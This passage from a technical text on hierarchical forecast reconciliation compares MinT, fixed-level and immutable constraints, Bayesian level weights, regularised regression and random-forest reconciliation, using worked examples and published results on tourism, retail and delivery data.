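The two-region firm shows what this protection costs and when it pays. Its base forecasts are 100 for the total, 60 for region A and 50 for region B, and the error variances on record are 4, 9 and 3, with no correlations. If the firm fixes the total at 100, the regions have to absorb the whole discrepancy of −10. In proportion to their variances, A gives up 7.5 and B gives up 2.5, so their forecasts become 52.5 and 47.5. The error variances after adjustment depend on whether the records are right:

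| | Total | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head office's true variance is 4, as recorded: MinT | 3.00 | 3.94 | 2.44 |
| Head office's true variance is 4, as recorded: fixed total | 4.00 | 4.50 | 2.50 |
| Head office's true variance is 1: MinT with the recorded variances | 1.31 | 2.99 | 2.33 |
| Head office's true variance is 1: fixed total | 1.00 | 2.81 | 2.31 |

If the records are right, fixing the total makes all three forecasts less accurate than MinT would. If head office has become much better than its record, perhaps because it has a new model, MinT makes both the total and the regional forecasts less accurate than fixing the total would. For the total, fixing is more accurate than MinT when the true variance of head office's forecast error is below about 1.7. Fixing the total therefore protects the firm against bad estimates of $W$, but loses accuracy when the estimates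 are good.

### Holding one level fixed at a time

In *Understanding forecast reconciliation*, Hollyman, Petropoulos and Tipping (2021) turned the idea of a fixed total into a general method. The method keeps the base forecasts of one level fixed and adjusts the bottom-level forecasts so that they add up to the fixed ones. It does the same for every other level and averages the results.

Suppose that each of the firm's regions has two stores, with base forecasts of 38 and 26 in region A and 30 and 16 in region B. The stores' error variances are 4, 2, 3 and 1. Di Fonzo and Girolimetto write the adjustment for a fixed total as

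$$\tilde{b}_i = \hat{b}_i + p_i\Big(\hat{y}_{\text{Total}} - \sum_j \hat{b}_j\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2},$$

where $\hat{b}_i$ is the base forecast for store $i$ and $\sigma_i^2$ is its variance. The stores' forecasts sum to 110, so the discrepancy is −10, and the four stores absorb 4, 2, 3 and 1 of it. Adding up the new store forecasts gives 58 for region A and 42 for region B.

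In the next pass, the regions' forecasts of 60 and 50 stay fixed, and the formula applies to each region separately. Region A's store forecasts must fall by 4 in total, split in the ratio 4:2. Region B's must rise by 4, split in the ratio 3:1. The total is now 110, whatever head office forecast. The last pass keeps the stores' forecasts fixed, which is bottom-up forecasting.

| | Total | Region A | Region B | Store 1 | Store 2 | Store 3 | Store 4 |
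|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base forecasts | 100 | 60 | 50 | 38 | 26 | 30 | 16 |
| Total fixed | 100 | 58 | 42 | 34 | 24 | 27 | 15 |
| Regions fixed | 110 | 60 | 50 | 35.3 | 24.7 | 33 | 17 |
| Stores fixed | 110 | 64 | 46 | 38 | 26 | 30 | 16 |
| Average | 106.7 | 60.7 | 46 | 35.8 | 24.9 | 30 | 16 |

Each of the three passes gives coherent forecasts, so their average is coherent too. But the average no longer protects any level. Head office's forecast of 100 becomes 106.7, the plain average of 100, 110 and 110. Di Fonzo and Girolimetto note that the stores' variances have no influence on this total.

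A single pass is a form of WLS in which the fixed level has an error variance of zero. Di Fonzo and Girolimetto derive it by minimising the weighted changes to the bottom-level forecasts,

$$(b - \hat{b})'\,W_b^{-1}(b - \hat{b}),$$

subject to the condition that $b$ adds up to the base forecasts of the chosen level. $W_b$ is the covariance matrix of the bottom-level errors. Hollyman and colleagues set its correlations to zero, but the derivation also works with a full matrix.

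The pass with a fixed total resembles top-down forecasting, since the total stays at 100 and the stores' forecasts are adjusted to match it. But top-down forecasting splits the total itself, whereas this method splits only the discrepancy. If the stores' forecasts already add up to the total, the method leaves them unchanged, so it is a projection and keeps unbiased forecasts unbiased. Hollyman and colleagues therefore present it as an unbiased kind of top-down forecasting.

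Di Fonzo and Girolimetto question that description for quantities that cannot be negative. Top-down forecasting with positive shares never splits a positive total into negative parts, but subtracting a share of the discrepancy can make a forecast negative if a small series has a large variance. When they reran the original experiment on Australian tourism, the pass with a fixed total produced negative numbers of visitor nights in 84 of 132 rounds of forecasting, for up to 47 of the 525 series. Ruling out negative values solves the problem but introduces bias.

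Their own variant lets the forecasts at the fixed level change. It assigns error variances to one upper level and the bottom level, then reconciles the two by WLS. If head office's variance is 10, equal to the sum of the stores' variances, the total rises by half of the discrepancy to 105, and the stores' forecasts fall by 2, 1, 1.5 and 0.5. Adding up the store forecasts gives the other levels, and a forecaster can average the passes as before. The variant suits a firm that trusts one level more than the others but doesn't consider it exact.

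#### The gain from averaging

The tourism data cover the nights that Australians spent away from home each month from 1998 to 2016, by destination and purpose of travel. Hollyman and colleagues forecast 1 to 12 months ahead from rolling eight-year windows. Di Fonzo and Girolimetto scored the results by taking each series' mean squared error relative to that of its base forecast, then the geometric mean over all series. The averaged method reduced this error by 2.9% and MinT with a shrunk matrix reduced it by 2.4%, while OLS increased it by 7.9%.

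The comparison between the first two was uneven. The averaged method used two sets of bottom-level forecasts, seasonal averages in the passes for the upper levels and exponential smoothing in the bottom-up pass, while MinT had only exponential smoothing. Di Fonzo and Girolimetto gave both methods the same material. They also excluded negative forecasts and left out the bottom-up pass, which uses no forecasts from the upper levels. The ratios below are relative to the base forecasts, so lower is better:

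| Bottom-level forecasts | MinT, shrunk matrix | Average of passes |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing | 0.975 | 0.979 |
| Seasonal averages | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| Both, with the two results averaged | 0.968 | 0.960 |

With one set of bottom-level forecasts, MinT matched or slightly beat averaging the passes, so the original advantage of averaging came mainly from the second forecasting model. With both sets, averaging beat MinT by almost one percentage point, and the gap was widest at the noisy bottom level (0.971 against 0.982). This fits Hollyman and colleagues' finding that simple combinations help most where the data are noisiest.

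Fixing a single level did little to improve accuracy here. With exponential smoothing throughout, fixing the total reduced the error by 0.6%, and fixing the best single level reduced it by 0.9%. Fixing either of two other levels increased the error relative to the base forecasts, by about 1% in one case and less than 0.1% in the other. Averaging the seven passes, each of which fixed a different level, reduced the error by 2.1%.

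### Immutable forecasts

The level-conditional method has to fix a whole level. A firm that wants to keep the total and three particular products needs something more flexible, and Zhang and colleagues provide it. They call a forecast immutable if reconciliation may not change it, and they let a forecaster choose immutable forecasts from several levels at once. The rest of the forecasts solve the familiar problem with one extra condition:

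$$\min_{\tilde{y}}\;(\hat{y} - \tilde{y})'\,W^{-1}(\hat{y} - \tilde{y}) \quad \text{subject to } \tilde{y} \text{ being coherent and } \tilde{u} = \hat{u},$$

where $u$ is the list of immutable series.

To solve it, the forecaster first describes the hierarchy differently. Usually the bottom-level series determine all the others, but other sets of series can do the same job. In the two-region firm, the total and region A determine region B, because B is the total minus A. Zhang and colleagues choose such a set so that it contains all the immutable series $u$, plus some free series $v$. The remaining series $w$ then follow from

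$$w = S_1 v + S_2 u.$$

If the firm fixes the total, $u$ is the total, $v$ is region A and $w$ is region B, with $S_1 = -1$ and $S_2 = 1$. Since $u$ is known, only $v$ is left to find, and there are two kinds of evidence about it: its own base forecast, and the base forecasts of $w$ after subtracting $S_2\hat{u}$. Weighted least squares combines them. For the firm, the task is to find the $x$ that minimises

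$$\frac{(x - 60)^2}{9} + \frac{(100 - x - 50)^2}{3}.$$

The solution is 52.5 for region A, which leaves 47.5 for region B, the same as before.

For the general case, Zhang and colleagues weight this smaller regression by the covariance matrix of the free series' errors. Its solution is the constrained minimum if those errors are uncorrelated with the errors of the immutable series, as in WLS. Otherwise the solution can differ, because the regression leaves out the correlations between the two groups.

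#### Which series a forecaster can fix

The firm cannot fix all three of its forecasts, because 60 and 50 do not add up to 100. The general rule is that no immutable series can be one that could be calculated from the others. Zhang and colleagues state this rule in terms of $S$. A hierarchy with $m$ bottom-level series can be described by any $m$ series whose rows of $S$ form an invertible matrix, and any or all of those series can be immutable. With four stores, the firm could fix the total, region A, store 1 and store 3, but not region A together with both of its stores.

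If a forecaster fixes as many series as the rule allows, the fixed forecasts determine all the others. If the two-region firm fixes the total at 100 and region A at 60, region B must be 40. The error variance for B is then 4 + 9 = 13, compared with 3 for B's own forecast. Making a forecast immutable shifts its share of the discrepancy to the free ones, so a forecaster should fix few forecasts or be sure that they are accurate.

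#### Why unbiasedness survives

If all the base forecasts are unbiased, the reconciled forecasts are too. The difference $\hat{w} - S_2\hat{u}$ has the same expected value as $w - S_2 u$, which equals $S_1 v$. The base forecasts of $v$ and this difference therefore both give unbiased information about $v$, so their weighted combination is an unbiased forecast of $v$. The immutable forecasts stay unbiased because they don't change, and the forecasts of the remaining series are sums and differences of unbiased forecasts. Zhang and colleagues show that their $G$ satisfies $GS = I$, the condition for a projection.

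The argument no longer holds if the forecaster also forbids negative values, because raising some forecasts to zero and leaving the others alone introduces bias. This rule applies only to the free series, so the forecaster has to correct any negative immutable forecasts beforehand.

### Noisy series below a steady total

Zhang and colleagues tested keeping the total's forecast fixed, using simulated data with a total, two middle series and four bottom series. Each bottom series had a trend, a seasonal pattern and random variation. Extra noise made the bottom level harder to forecast, but much of it raised one series in a pair and lowered the other by the same amount, so it cancelled out in their sum. They simulated 324 months of data 1,000 times and tested the forecasts on the last 24 months.

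In the harder version, exponential smoothing forecast the total, and ARIMA models, which predict a series from its own recent values and errors, forecast everything below. The root mean squared errors were:

| | Total | Middle | Bottom | Average over levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base forecasts | 21.21 | 13.22 | 8.85 | 14.43 |
| OLS | 21.36 | 12.78 | 8.65 | 14.26 |
| MinT, shrunk matrix | 21.97 | 12.95 | 8.71 | 14.54 |
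| MinT, shrunk matrix, total fixed | 21.21 | 12.65 | 8.60 | 14.15 |

MinT made the forecast of the total 3.6% worse, and its average accuracy over the levels was also worse than that of the base forecasts. This could not have happened with the true $W$ and unbiased base forecasts, so at least one of those two conditions failed badly. OLS, which does not estimate $W$, did less damage. Keeping the base forecast of the total unchanged prevented the loss at the top and also improved both lower levels, as it did for the firm whose head office forecast was better than its record suggested.

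Fixing the total was worthwhile more because the models at the lower levels were poor than because the data were noisy. When exponential smoothing forecast every series, MinT raised the error of the total only to 21.27, and the average error over levels was 14.03 without the constraint and 14.00 with it. Zhang and colleagues also ran the simulation without the extra noise. With ARIMA below the total, the constraint lowered the average error from 14.06 to 13.70, about as much as in the noisy data. With exponential smoothing for every series, it made no difference.

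In a more extreme example, Zhang and colleagues forecast daily views of Wikipedia articles about social networks, a set of 1,041 series with about a year of history. With exponential smoothing for every series, MinT with a shrunk matrix more than doubled the error of the total, from 12,210 to 25,268, perhaps because a year of data is too little to estimate so many correlations well. WLS with a fixed total did best. Its average error over the main levels was 4,640, against 4,992 for the base forecasts and 5,577 for WLS without the fixed total.

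Even so, its forecasts were not balanced. Compared with the base forecasts, the error was 13% higher for views by type of access (desktop, mobile app or mobile web) and 6% higher at the bottom level. A constraint protects only the series it covers, so the weights can still make forecasts for the other series less accurate.

### Promotions at a Chinese retailer

Zhang and colleagues' largest test uses daily sales of 1,905 food items in 40 subcategories at a Chinese online retailer. The forecasts covered eight promotions between October 2020 and September 2021, including Singles' Day, the country's biggest shopping festival. Promotional sales are hard to forecast for new items, which have been through few or no promotions.

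They made three groups of forecasts immutable. The first was the total, because its pattern is clear. The second was items with mostly zero sales, and fixing these also shrinks the problem from thousands of series to hundreds. The third was items with more than a year of history, because their forecasts drew on more past promotions. That left only the forecasts for subcategories and newer items to adjust so that everything added up. They estimated the error variances for WLS from past promotions only, because forecasts are less reliable during promotions than on ordinary days.

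The mean absolute scaled errors for WLS, with negative forecasts ruled out, were:

| | Base forecasts | WLS | WLS with immutable forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 2.94 | 2.77 | 2.94 |
| Subcategories | 2.66 | 2.40 | 2.47 |
| Newer items | 2.04 | 1.83 | 1.88 |
| Items with mostly zero sales | 0.11 | 1.52 | 0.11 |
| Items with more than a year of history | 1.08 | 1.19 | 1.08 |

Ordinary WLS was more accurate than the immutable version for the total, the subcategories and the newer items, but it multiplied the error for the rarely sold items by about fourteen and made forecasts for the older items 10% worse. The immutable version was at least as accurate as the base forecasts in every group, so it passes both tests of balance, while ordinary WLS fails the second.

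However, the total was a poor choice of immutable forecast. Zhang and colleagues fixed it because they trusted it, but using the other forecasts to adjust it would have improved it by 6%. Fixing only the two groups of items might have kept most of both advantages, but they did not report that combination.

The constraint also did not make up for bad weights. With OLS, the immutable version had an error of 4.94 for the subcategories and 4.31 for the newer items, roughly double the errors of the base forecasts. All the adjustments fell on the few series that were free to change, and OLS's equal weights spread them without regard to each series' size or reliability.

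### Choosing the immutable series automatically

Zhang and colleagues picked the immutable series by judgement and suggested automating the choice. Wen, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Coherent forecasts for tourism demand with automated immutability constraints*, propose two ways to do so. One groups the series into clusters and spreads the immutable ones across the levels. The other chooses them by penalised optimisation, which adds a penalty term to the quantity being minimised.

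Wen and colleagues aim to preserve the forecasts of strategically important series while improving accuracy. These goals can conflict. Past data can show that a forecast is reliable, but not that a ministry has already built its budget on it. An important forecast can also benefit from adjustment, as the retailer's total did despite its clear pattern. Automatically choosing which forecasts to fix is most useful when the reason for fixing them is their accuracy, but the planner has to name the series when the reason is a commitment or an expert's knowledge.

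### Giving a level more weight inside the model

All these methods adjust forecasts after the models have produced them. *Hierarchical Bayes meets hierarchical forecasting* instead describes a way to favour a level while the models are learning. A Bayesian model starts with a prior distribution, which states how plausible each value of its parameters is before it sees the data, and then updates it. The method has three parts:

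- Shared priors. Each series has its own model, but the parameters of related series come from a common distribution, which the model also learns. A series with little data therefore borrows from its relatives.

- A penalty on discrepancies. Parameter values become less plausible if the fitted values for the parent and its children fail to add up. The penalty is soft, so some discrepancy can remain.

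- Level weights. The data of a favoured series count $\lambda$ times, so the model fits that series more closely and lets the others adapt.

For a total and its parts, with the weight on the total, the updated distribution is

$$p(\theta, \varphi \mid y) \propto p(d \mid \theta)\; p(y_{\text{Total}} \mid \theta_{\text{Total}})^{\lambda} \prod_{i \neq \text{Total}} p(y_i \mid \theta_i)\; p(\varphi)\prod_i p(\theta_i \mid \varphi).$$

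Here $\theta_i$ holds the parameters of series $i$, $\varphi$ describes the common distribution, and $d$ lists the discrepancies between fitted values. When $\lambda = 1$, the total gets no special treatment. A favoured forecast can still change, unlike an immutable one. The method also avoids the main weakness of MinT, which is the need to estimate $W$.

#### Simulated data

The simulation used four bottom series, two middle series and a total, with models chosen not to match the process that generated the data. Shared priors helped most when data were scarce. Compared with separate Bayesian models, they reduced the overall scaled error by 3.8% with 10 past observations, 1.1% with 20 and 0.2% with 50.

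In *Hierarchical Bayes meets hierarchical forecasting*, giving extra weight to the total raised its root mean squared error from 12.85 to 12.94, with 50 observations and the same penalty on discrepancies. The paper's text reports an improvement at the top level, but its results table shows one only in the coverage of the prediction intervals. Separate models without any penalty had a lower error for the total, at 12.50. Doubling the weight of the bottom level instead lowered the errors at all three levels, though by less than 1%.

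The models fit the bottom series better than the total, so extra weight on the total pulled the other series' parameters toward a worse model. A series' importance to the planner is therefore not enough reason to give it a high weight.

#### Australian tourism

The weights helped on the tourism data because the models for the upper levels were good enough. The forecasts were for 1 to 12 months ahead, with eight-year windows as before. The table gives the root mean squared error for Australia and for the four purposes of travel. Coverage is the share of actual national values that fell inside the 95% prediction intervals, so it should be close to 95%. The last column is the average gap between the national forecast and the sum of the regional forecasts.

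| Model | Error, Australia | Error, purposes | Coverage, Australia | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 1,817 | 688 | 94.7% | 321 |
| Separate models, then MinT | 1,782 | 686 | 88.2% | 0 |
| Shared priors | 1,806 | 687 | 94.3% | 286 |
| Shared priors and penalty | 1,884 | 707 | 90.6% | 68 |
| Shared priors, penalty, weight on the total | 1,764 | 682 | 90.0% | 235 |

The penalty alone brought the forecasts closer together but made the national forecast worse. Adding a weight on the total made the national forecast better than it had been without the penalty, with an error 2.9% below that of separate models and 1% below that of MinT. The errors for states, zones and regions were about the same as with shared priors alone. Putting the weight on the purposes of travel instead gave the lowest error for purposes, 675.

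Most of the discrepancy came back, though. These forecasts are more accurate than those of separate models at every level, but they do not add up, and the gap of 235 is about 13% of the typical national error. A planner who needs figures that add up would still have to reconcile them, which would change the favoured forecast again.

The weight also made the model overconfident, because counting the same data many times makes the parameters look more certain than they are. This is partly why the national intervals contained 90% of the outcomes instead of 95%. MinT's intervals were worse, containing 88% after separate models and 80% after shared priors.

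Computing time limits the method to fairly small hierarchies. The tourism model covered fewer than 450 series, but each window took up to four hours on a high-performance computer with the tighter penalty, and the calculation did not converge with an even tighter one. The shared priors also require the series to resemble each other and use the same kind of model. Otherwise, *Hierarchical Bayes meets hierarchical forecasting* recommends keeping only the penalty and the weights, though the expected gain from favouring a level is then smaller.

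## Accepting some bias in exchange for lower variance

MinT has the smallest error variance among projections, the linear adjustments that keep unbiased forecasts unbiased. Ben Taieb and Koo (2019), in *Regularized Regression for Hierarchical Forecasting Without Unbiasedness Conditions*, argue that forecasters should consider methods other than projections. Base forecasts can be biased, in which case a projection has no unbiasedness to preserve. Even when they are unbiased, a planner usually cares more about small errors than about errors that average to zero. Di Modica, Pinson and Ben Taieb, in *Online Forecast Reconciliation in Wind Power Prediction*, also call the unbiasedness assumptions behind most reconciliation methods unrealistic.

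MinT requires unbiased forecasts, but forecasts that use only a series' own past are rarely unbiased, and they are slow to reflect events. If a large customer leaves, a model fitted to last year's sales will forecast too much for months.

Suppose all three of the two-region firm's forecasts run 10% too high, so that they are 110, 66 and 44 in a month when expected sales are 100, 60 and 40. These forecasts add up, so every projection leaves them unchanged. Dividing each regional forecast by 1.1 and adding up would correct all three. The matrix that does this is

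$$G = \frac{1}{1.1}\begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix},$$

which violates the condition $GS = I$, because $GS$ equals $I/1.1$.

Nguyen and colleagues show that the condition is sufficient to keep unbiased forecasts unbiased, but not always necessary. If region A's expected sales are always 60% of the total, splitting an unbiased total forecast 60 to 40 gives unbiased regional forecasts, even though the split doesn't meet the condition. The same can happen in larger hierarchies when a few common factors drive the expected sales of many series.

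Panagiotelis, Athanasopoulos and colleagues recommend that a firm correct the bias in its forecasts first and then reconcile them with a projection. This is a good defence of projections when the bias is steady, but it doesn't address the other argument against them, that a forecaster may want to introduce some bias on purpose to reduce variance.

### How a biased adjustment can reduce the error

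Let $\delta$ be the list of the base forecasts' average errors and $\beta$ the list of expected bottom-level sales, as before. Ben Taieb and Koo's argument rests on splitting the expected squared error over all series into two parts:

$$E\|y - \tilde{y}\|^2 = \big\|SG\delta + (S - SGS)\beta\big\|^2 + \operatorname{tr}\operatorname{Var}(y - \tilde{y}).$$

The first part is squared bias. It combines the base forecasts' own bias, which the adjustment spreads among the series ($SG\delta$), and the bias the adjustment adds ($(S - SGS)\beta$). The second part is the total variance. MinT assumes that $\delta$ is zero and requires $SGS = S$, so the first part is zero and MinT minimises only the variance. Ben Taieb and Koo minimise the sum of the two parts.

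For a single series, $S$ is 1 and $G$ is a multiplier $k$. Take an item with expected sales of 2 a day and a forecast that is 0 on half of the days and 4 on the other half, regardless of what will sell. The forecast is unbiased and has a variance of 4. Halving it ($k = 0.5$) gives 0 or 2, which is 1 too low on average but has a variance of 1. The mean squared distance from expected sales falls from 4 to 2, of which 1 is squared bias and 1 is variance. A projection would require $k = 1$, which leaves the forecast unchanged.

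Halving the forecasts of a hundred such items would make their total 100 too low on average, because the biases add up. Using all hundred forecasts to adjust each item reduces this bias. If the forecasts are independent, the best weights set each item's adjusted forecast to about a hundredth of the sum of the original forecasts, which makes the total 2 too low on average.

### Learning the weights from past forecasts

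Ben Taieb and Koo choose $G$ by empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which means picking the rule that would have had the smallest error on past data. The forecaster fits the models to an early part of the history, forecasts the next period, moves forward by one period and repeats. This produces $N$ sets of forecasts for periods that the models had not seen. For forecasts one period ahead, $G$ then minimises

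$$\frac{1}{Nn}\sum_{t}\big\|y_{t+1} - SG\,\hat{y}_{t+1}\big\|^2,$$

where $n$ is the number of series. Put the past base forecasts in a matrix $\hat{Y}$ and the actual bottom-level values in a matrix $B$, with one row per period. The solution is

$$G = B'\hat{Y}(\hat{Y}'\hat{Y})^{-1}.$$

Each row of $G$ contains the weights from an ordinary regression of one bottom-level series on the base forecasts of all series. The solution does not depend on $S$, so minimising the errors at every level gives the same weights as minimising them at the bottom only.

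In theory, this method cannot do worse than MinT, because it searches a larger set of matrices. Wickramasuriya proves that a version using known means and covariances has a mean squared error no larger than MinT's for any series. If the base forecasts are unbiased and the reconciled forecasts must be too, the two methods converge to the same weights as the history grows.

The main objection is that a forecaster has to estimate $G$ from a short history. With $m$ bottom-level series and $k$ series above them, $G$ has $m(m + k)$ coefficients. One of Ben Taieb and Koo's test hierarchies has 200 bottom-level series and 7 above them, so $G$ has 41,400 coefficients. The regression for each bottom-level series has 207 unknowns but only 120 days of past forecasts, so infinitely many matrices fit the past perfectly.

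Apart from its effect on bias, the condition $GS = I$ keeps the estimates stable. It imposes $m^2$ equations on $G$, which leaves $mk$ free coefficients, or 1,400 in this hierarchy. Dropping the condition makes the estimates less stable.

The problem gets worse as the base forecasts improve. They come closer to adding up, so the total's forecast adds almost no information to the regression beyond what the other forecasts provide. Nguyen and colleagues, who propose their own information combination method, also warn that regressions on such nearly redundant forecasts are imprecise.

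### Penalising the coefficients

The reply to this objection is regularisation, which adds a penalty for large or numerous adjustments. Ben Taieb (2017), in *Regularization in Hierarchical Time Series Forecasting*, had already used a penalised regression on electricity data to make most adjustments exactly zero. Ben Taieb and Koo's preferred version penalises the distance from bottom-up forecasting:

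$$\min_G\; \frac{1}{Nn}\big\|Y - \hat{Y}G'S'\big\|^2 + \lambda\sum_{i,j}\big|G_{ij} - G^{\text{BU}}_{ij}\big|.$$

$Y$ holds the actual values of all series, and $G^{\text{BU}}$ is the bottom-up matrix. If $\lambda$ is very large, the result is the bottom-up forecast. With a smaller $\lambda$, a store's forecast differs from the bottom-up one only where other forecasts have helped to predict that store in the past. The forecaster sets $\lambda$ by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that predicts left-out data best. Penalising the distance of $G$ from zero would also make $G$ sparse, but it would pull the forecasts toward zero, which makes little sense for sales.

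Ben Taieb and Koo tested the methods on simulated data, daily traffic in San Francisco and daily views of Wikipedia articles, with 100 hierarchies for each dataset. The table gives the mean squared error over all series relative to the base forecasts, one period ahead. They omitted unpenalised ERM for the traffic and Wikipedia data because its forecasts were very poor.

| Data | Base model | ERM | Penalised ERM | MinT, shrunk matrix |
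|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 7 series | ARIMA | 1.023 | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| Simulated, 7 series | Exponential smoothing | 0.945 | 0.934 | 0.999 |
| Simulated, 126 series | ARIMA | 1.669 | 0.986 | 0.984 |
| Simulated, 126 series | Exponential smoothing | 1.803 | 0.957 | 0.996 |
| Traffic, 207 series | ARIMA | – | 0.906 | 0.948 |
| Traffic, 207 series | Exponential smoothing | – | 0.992 | 0.895 |
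| Wikipedia, 199 series | ARIMA | – | 0.981 | 0.976 |
| Wikipedia, 199 series | Exponential smoothing | – | 0.986 | 0.983 |

The objection was right about plain ERM, which increased the error by 67% and 80% in the larger simulated hierarchy. Adding the penalty removed this increase. Penalised ERM beat MinT in three of the eight comparisons and lost in five, mostly by small margins. The theory predicts a gain when the forecasting model is wrong, and penalised ERM's clear wins on simulated data came with exponential smoothing, which was the wrong model for data generated by ARMA processes (ARIMA's simplest form). With the right model, MinT was slightly better.

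The advantage is not reliable. On the traffic data, penalised ERM's error was about 4% lower than MinT's with ARIMA forecasts, but 11% higher with exponential smoothing. In the second case, even plain bottom-up forecasting did better than penalised ERM, and the bottom-level error rose from 1.82 to 1.88. Ben Taieb and Koo also first removed trends and seasonal patterns from all the series. Raw sales would be a harder test, because weights learned in one season may not suit the next.

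### One machine-learning model per bottom series

A regression gives each base forecast a fixed weight. Spiliotis, Abolghasemi and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical forecast reconciliation with machine learning*, replace it with models whose weights can depend on the situation. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Make one-step-ahead base forecasts for many past periods, as in ERM.
2. For each bottom-level series, train a separate model. Its inputs are the base forecasts of all series in the hierarchy, and its target is the series' actual value.
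3. Make base forecasts for the future and feed them into the trained models.
4. Add up the models' outputs to get the forecasts for all higher levels.

The models consist of decision trees, which sort past months by rules such as "the national forecast was above 100" and predict the average outcome in each group. A random forest averages many trees, each grown on a random sample of the records. XGBoost grows trees one after another, each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones. Both kinds of model can leave out the national forecast in ordinary months and use it in unusual ones, which no fixed $G$ can do. However, a random forest averages past outcomes, so it can't predict a value above the highest of them, which is a drawback for growing series.

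This procedure does not guarantee that unbiased forecasts stay unbiased. Only the last step makes the forecasts coherent, so the models can change forecasts that already add up.

#### Tourism and breakfast cereal

Spiliotis and colleagues used two datasets. The first covers Australian tourism over 240 months, with 76 regions, 27 zones, 7 states and territories, and the national total. The second covers 55 breakfast products over 120 weeks, each sold by two retailers with six distribution centres per retailer. They forecast tourism up to 12 months ahead and the breakfast products up to 8 weeks ahead, using ARIMA-type models that included prices for the breakfast products. The baselines were bottom-up, top-down with historical shares, and MinT with structural weights and with a shrunk covariance matrix.

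The table shows the root mean squared scaled error, the squared-error counterpart of the MASE:

| Method | Australia | States | Zones | Regions | Product total | Retailers | Distribution centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up | 1.439 | 1.314 | 1.186 | 1.124 | 0.653 | 0.710 | 0.741 |
| Top-down | 1.238 | 1.630 | 1.460 | 1.297 | 0.684 | 1.118 | 1.314 |
| MinT, shrunk matrix | 1.265 | 1.214 | 1.120 | 1.086 | 0.654 | 0.713 | 0.742 |
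| Random forest | 1.261 | 1.208 | 1.104 | 1.066 | 0.625 | 0.675 | 0.703 |
| XGBoost | 1.255 | 1.208 | 1.101 | 1.064 | 0.654 | 0.719 | 0.759 |

For tourism, both machine-learning methods beat MinT at every level, but by 2% at most. On the MASE, MinT was slightly better for the states, at 0.956 against 0.964 for the random forest. For the breakfast products, the random forest beat MinT by 4% to 5% at every level, and by 12% to 14% on the MASE. On squared errors, XGBoost matched MinT for the product total and did worse at both lower levels. Spiliotis and colleagues report larger gains of 14% to 26% for these products, but they compare against the average of all four baselines. One of these, top-down, had a MASE 79% above MinT's for the distribution centres.

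They didn't report the base forecasts separately, but the top-down row contains them for the top level and the bottom-up row for the bottom level. At those two levels, the random forest improved on the base forecasts everywhere except for Australia as a whole, where its error was 2% higher. That is close enough to count as balanced at both levels. XGBoost made the forecasts for the distribution centres 2% worse.

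The results on bias support the case against projections. Spiliotis and colleagues measured bias as the absolute value of the average error over each forecast window, scaled like the MASE. For the national total, it was 0.845 for the base forecasts, 0.935 for MinT and 0.779 for XGBoost. MinT increased the bias because it let biased regional forecasts influence a less biased national one. The measure overstates bias for all three methods, since even an unbiased forecast's errors rarely cancel out over a single year.

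These models had very little data to learn from. Each tourism model started with 108 monthly records for 111 inputs, and each breakfast product model with 26 weekly records for 15 inputs. Random forests tolerate this better than an unpenalised regression does because they average many trees, consider only a few randomly chosen inputs at each split (two to six here) and stop splitting when the groups get small. This is also regularisation, though without an explicit penalty. The short histories also explain why Spiliotis and colleagues trained the models on one-step forecasts and then applied them up to 12 months ahead. Training on longer horizons would have left even fewer records.

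#### Half-hourly deliveries

More frequent data ease the shortage of observations. In *Cross-Temporal Forecast Reconciliation at Digital Platforms with Machine Learning*, Rombouts, Ternes and Wilms (2024) forecast demand for a courier platform in London at the level of 117 delivery areas, 18 zones and the whole city. The forecasts also have to add up over time, from half-hours to hours to days. Four weeks of past forecasts give 952 half-hourly records for each area. They also reduced the inputs from 408 to 138 by keeping only the half-hourly forecasts for every area, zone and the city, plus the area's own hourly and daily forecasts. In small trials, the full set of inputs gave no substantial gain in London.

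The table shows the sum of absolute errors as a percentage of actual demand, with base forecasts from exponential smoothing. The linear method is the best of the five that Rombouts and colleagues tried.

| | Areas, half-hour | Areas, day | City, half-hour | City, day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base forecasts | 31.8 | 8.4 | 16.2 | 4.7 |
| Best linear method | 30.7 | 15.4 | 13.5 | 11.2 |
| Random forest | 28.1 | 10.6 | 9.6 | 6.7 |
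| XGBoost, default settings | 31.6 | 11.9 | 9.2 | 6.3 |

The random forest beat the linear methods in every column, and it reduced the base error by about 40% for the city's half-hourly demand. XGBoost with default settings was less accurate than the best linear method for the areas' half-hourly demand. Tuning its settings made it as accurate as the random forest there, but the tuning took a lot of computing time.

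None of these forecasts are balanced. The base forecasts of daily demand were more accurate than every reconciled version, and the random forest increased the daily error by 27% for the areas and 43% for the city. The models are trained to predict single half-hours, so a small average error in each of the 34 half-hours of a working day can add up to a large daily one. The platform may accept larger daily errors because it sets couriers' pay from the half-hourly area forecasts, but it sets area budgets from daily forecasts.

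Another base method repeated last week's demand. Its forecasts already add up, so linear reconciliation doesn't change them, but the random forest reduced the areas' half-hourly error from 35.8% to 27.6%, about as low as with more elaborate base forecasts. For the whole city, though, repeating last week's half-hourly demand was more accurate than any reconciled forecast.

Manchester offers the clearest case of biased base forecasts. In June 2023 demand in some of the city's 24 delivery areas shifted abruptly, while the city's total hardly changed. The table gives the half-hourly error for the areas, in percent, with seasonal ARIMA base forecasts:

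| | Before the shift | First month | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base forecasts | 35.5 | 81.2 | 71.7 |
| Best linear method | 34.4 | 78.9 | 69.3 |
| Random forest | 32.3 | 80.0 | 42.1 |

During the first month, the random forest did slightly worse than the best linear method because most of its training data came from before the shift. After that, all four weeks of its training data came from the new conditions, so it learned how far off the base forecasts now were, while the linear methods could only redistribute the errors. The random forest's advantage was smaller on the MASE.

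#### A software toolbox and a loss to linear reconciliation

The FoRecoML package, which Girolimetto and colleagues describe alongside their software for linear methods, implements this approach for hierarchies across series, across time or both. A user supplies past base forecasts and the matching actual values, then chooses a random forest, XGBoost, LightGBM or another learner. The package can save a trained model and apply it to new forecasts without retraining.

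To avoid having too many inputs, a model can use only the bottom-level base forecasts, or only those on the path from its own series up to the total, instead of all base forecasts. For the two-region firm with four stores, using only the path would give store 1's model three inputs (the total, region A and store 1) instead of seven.

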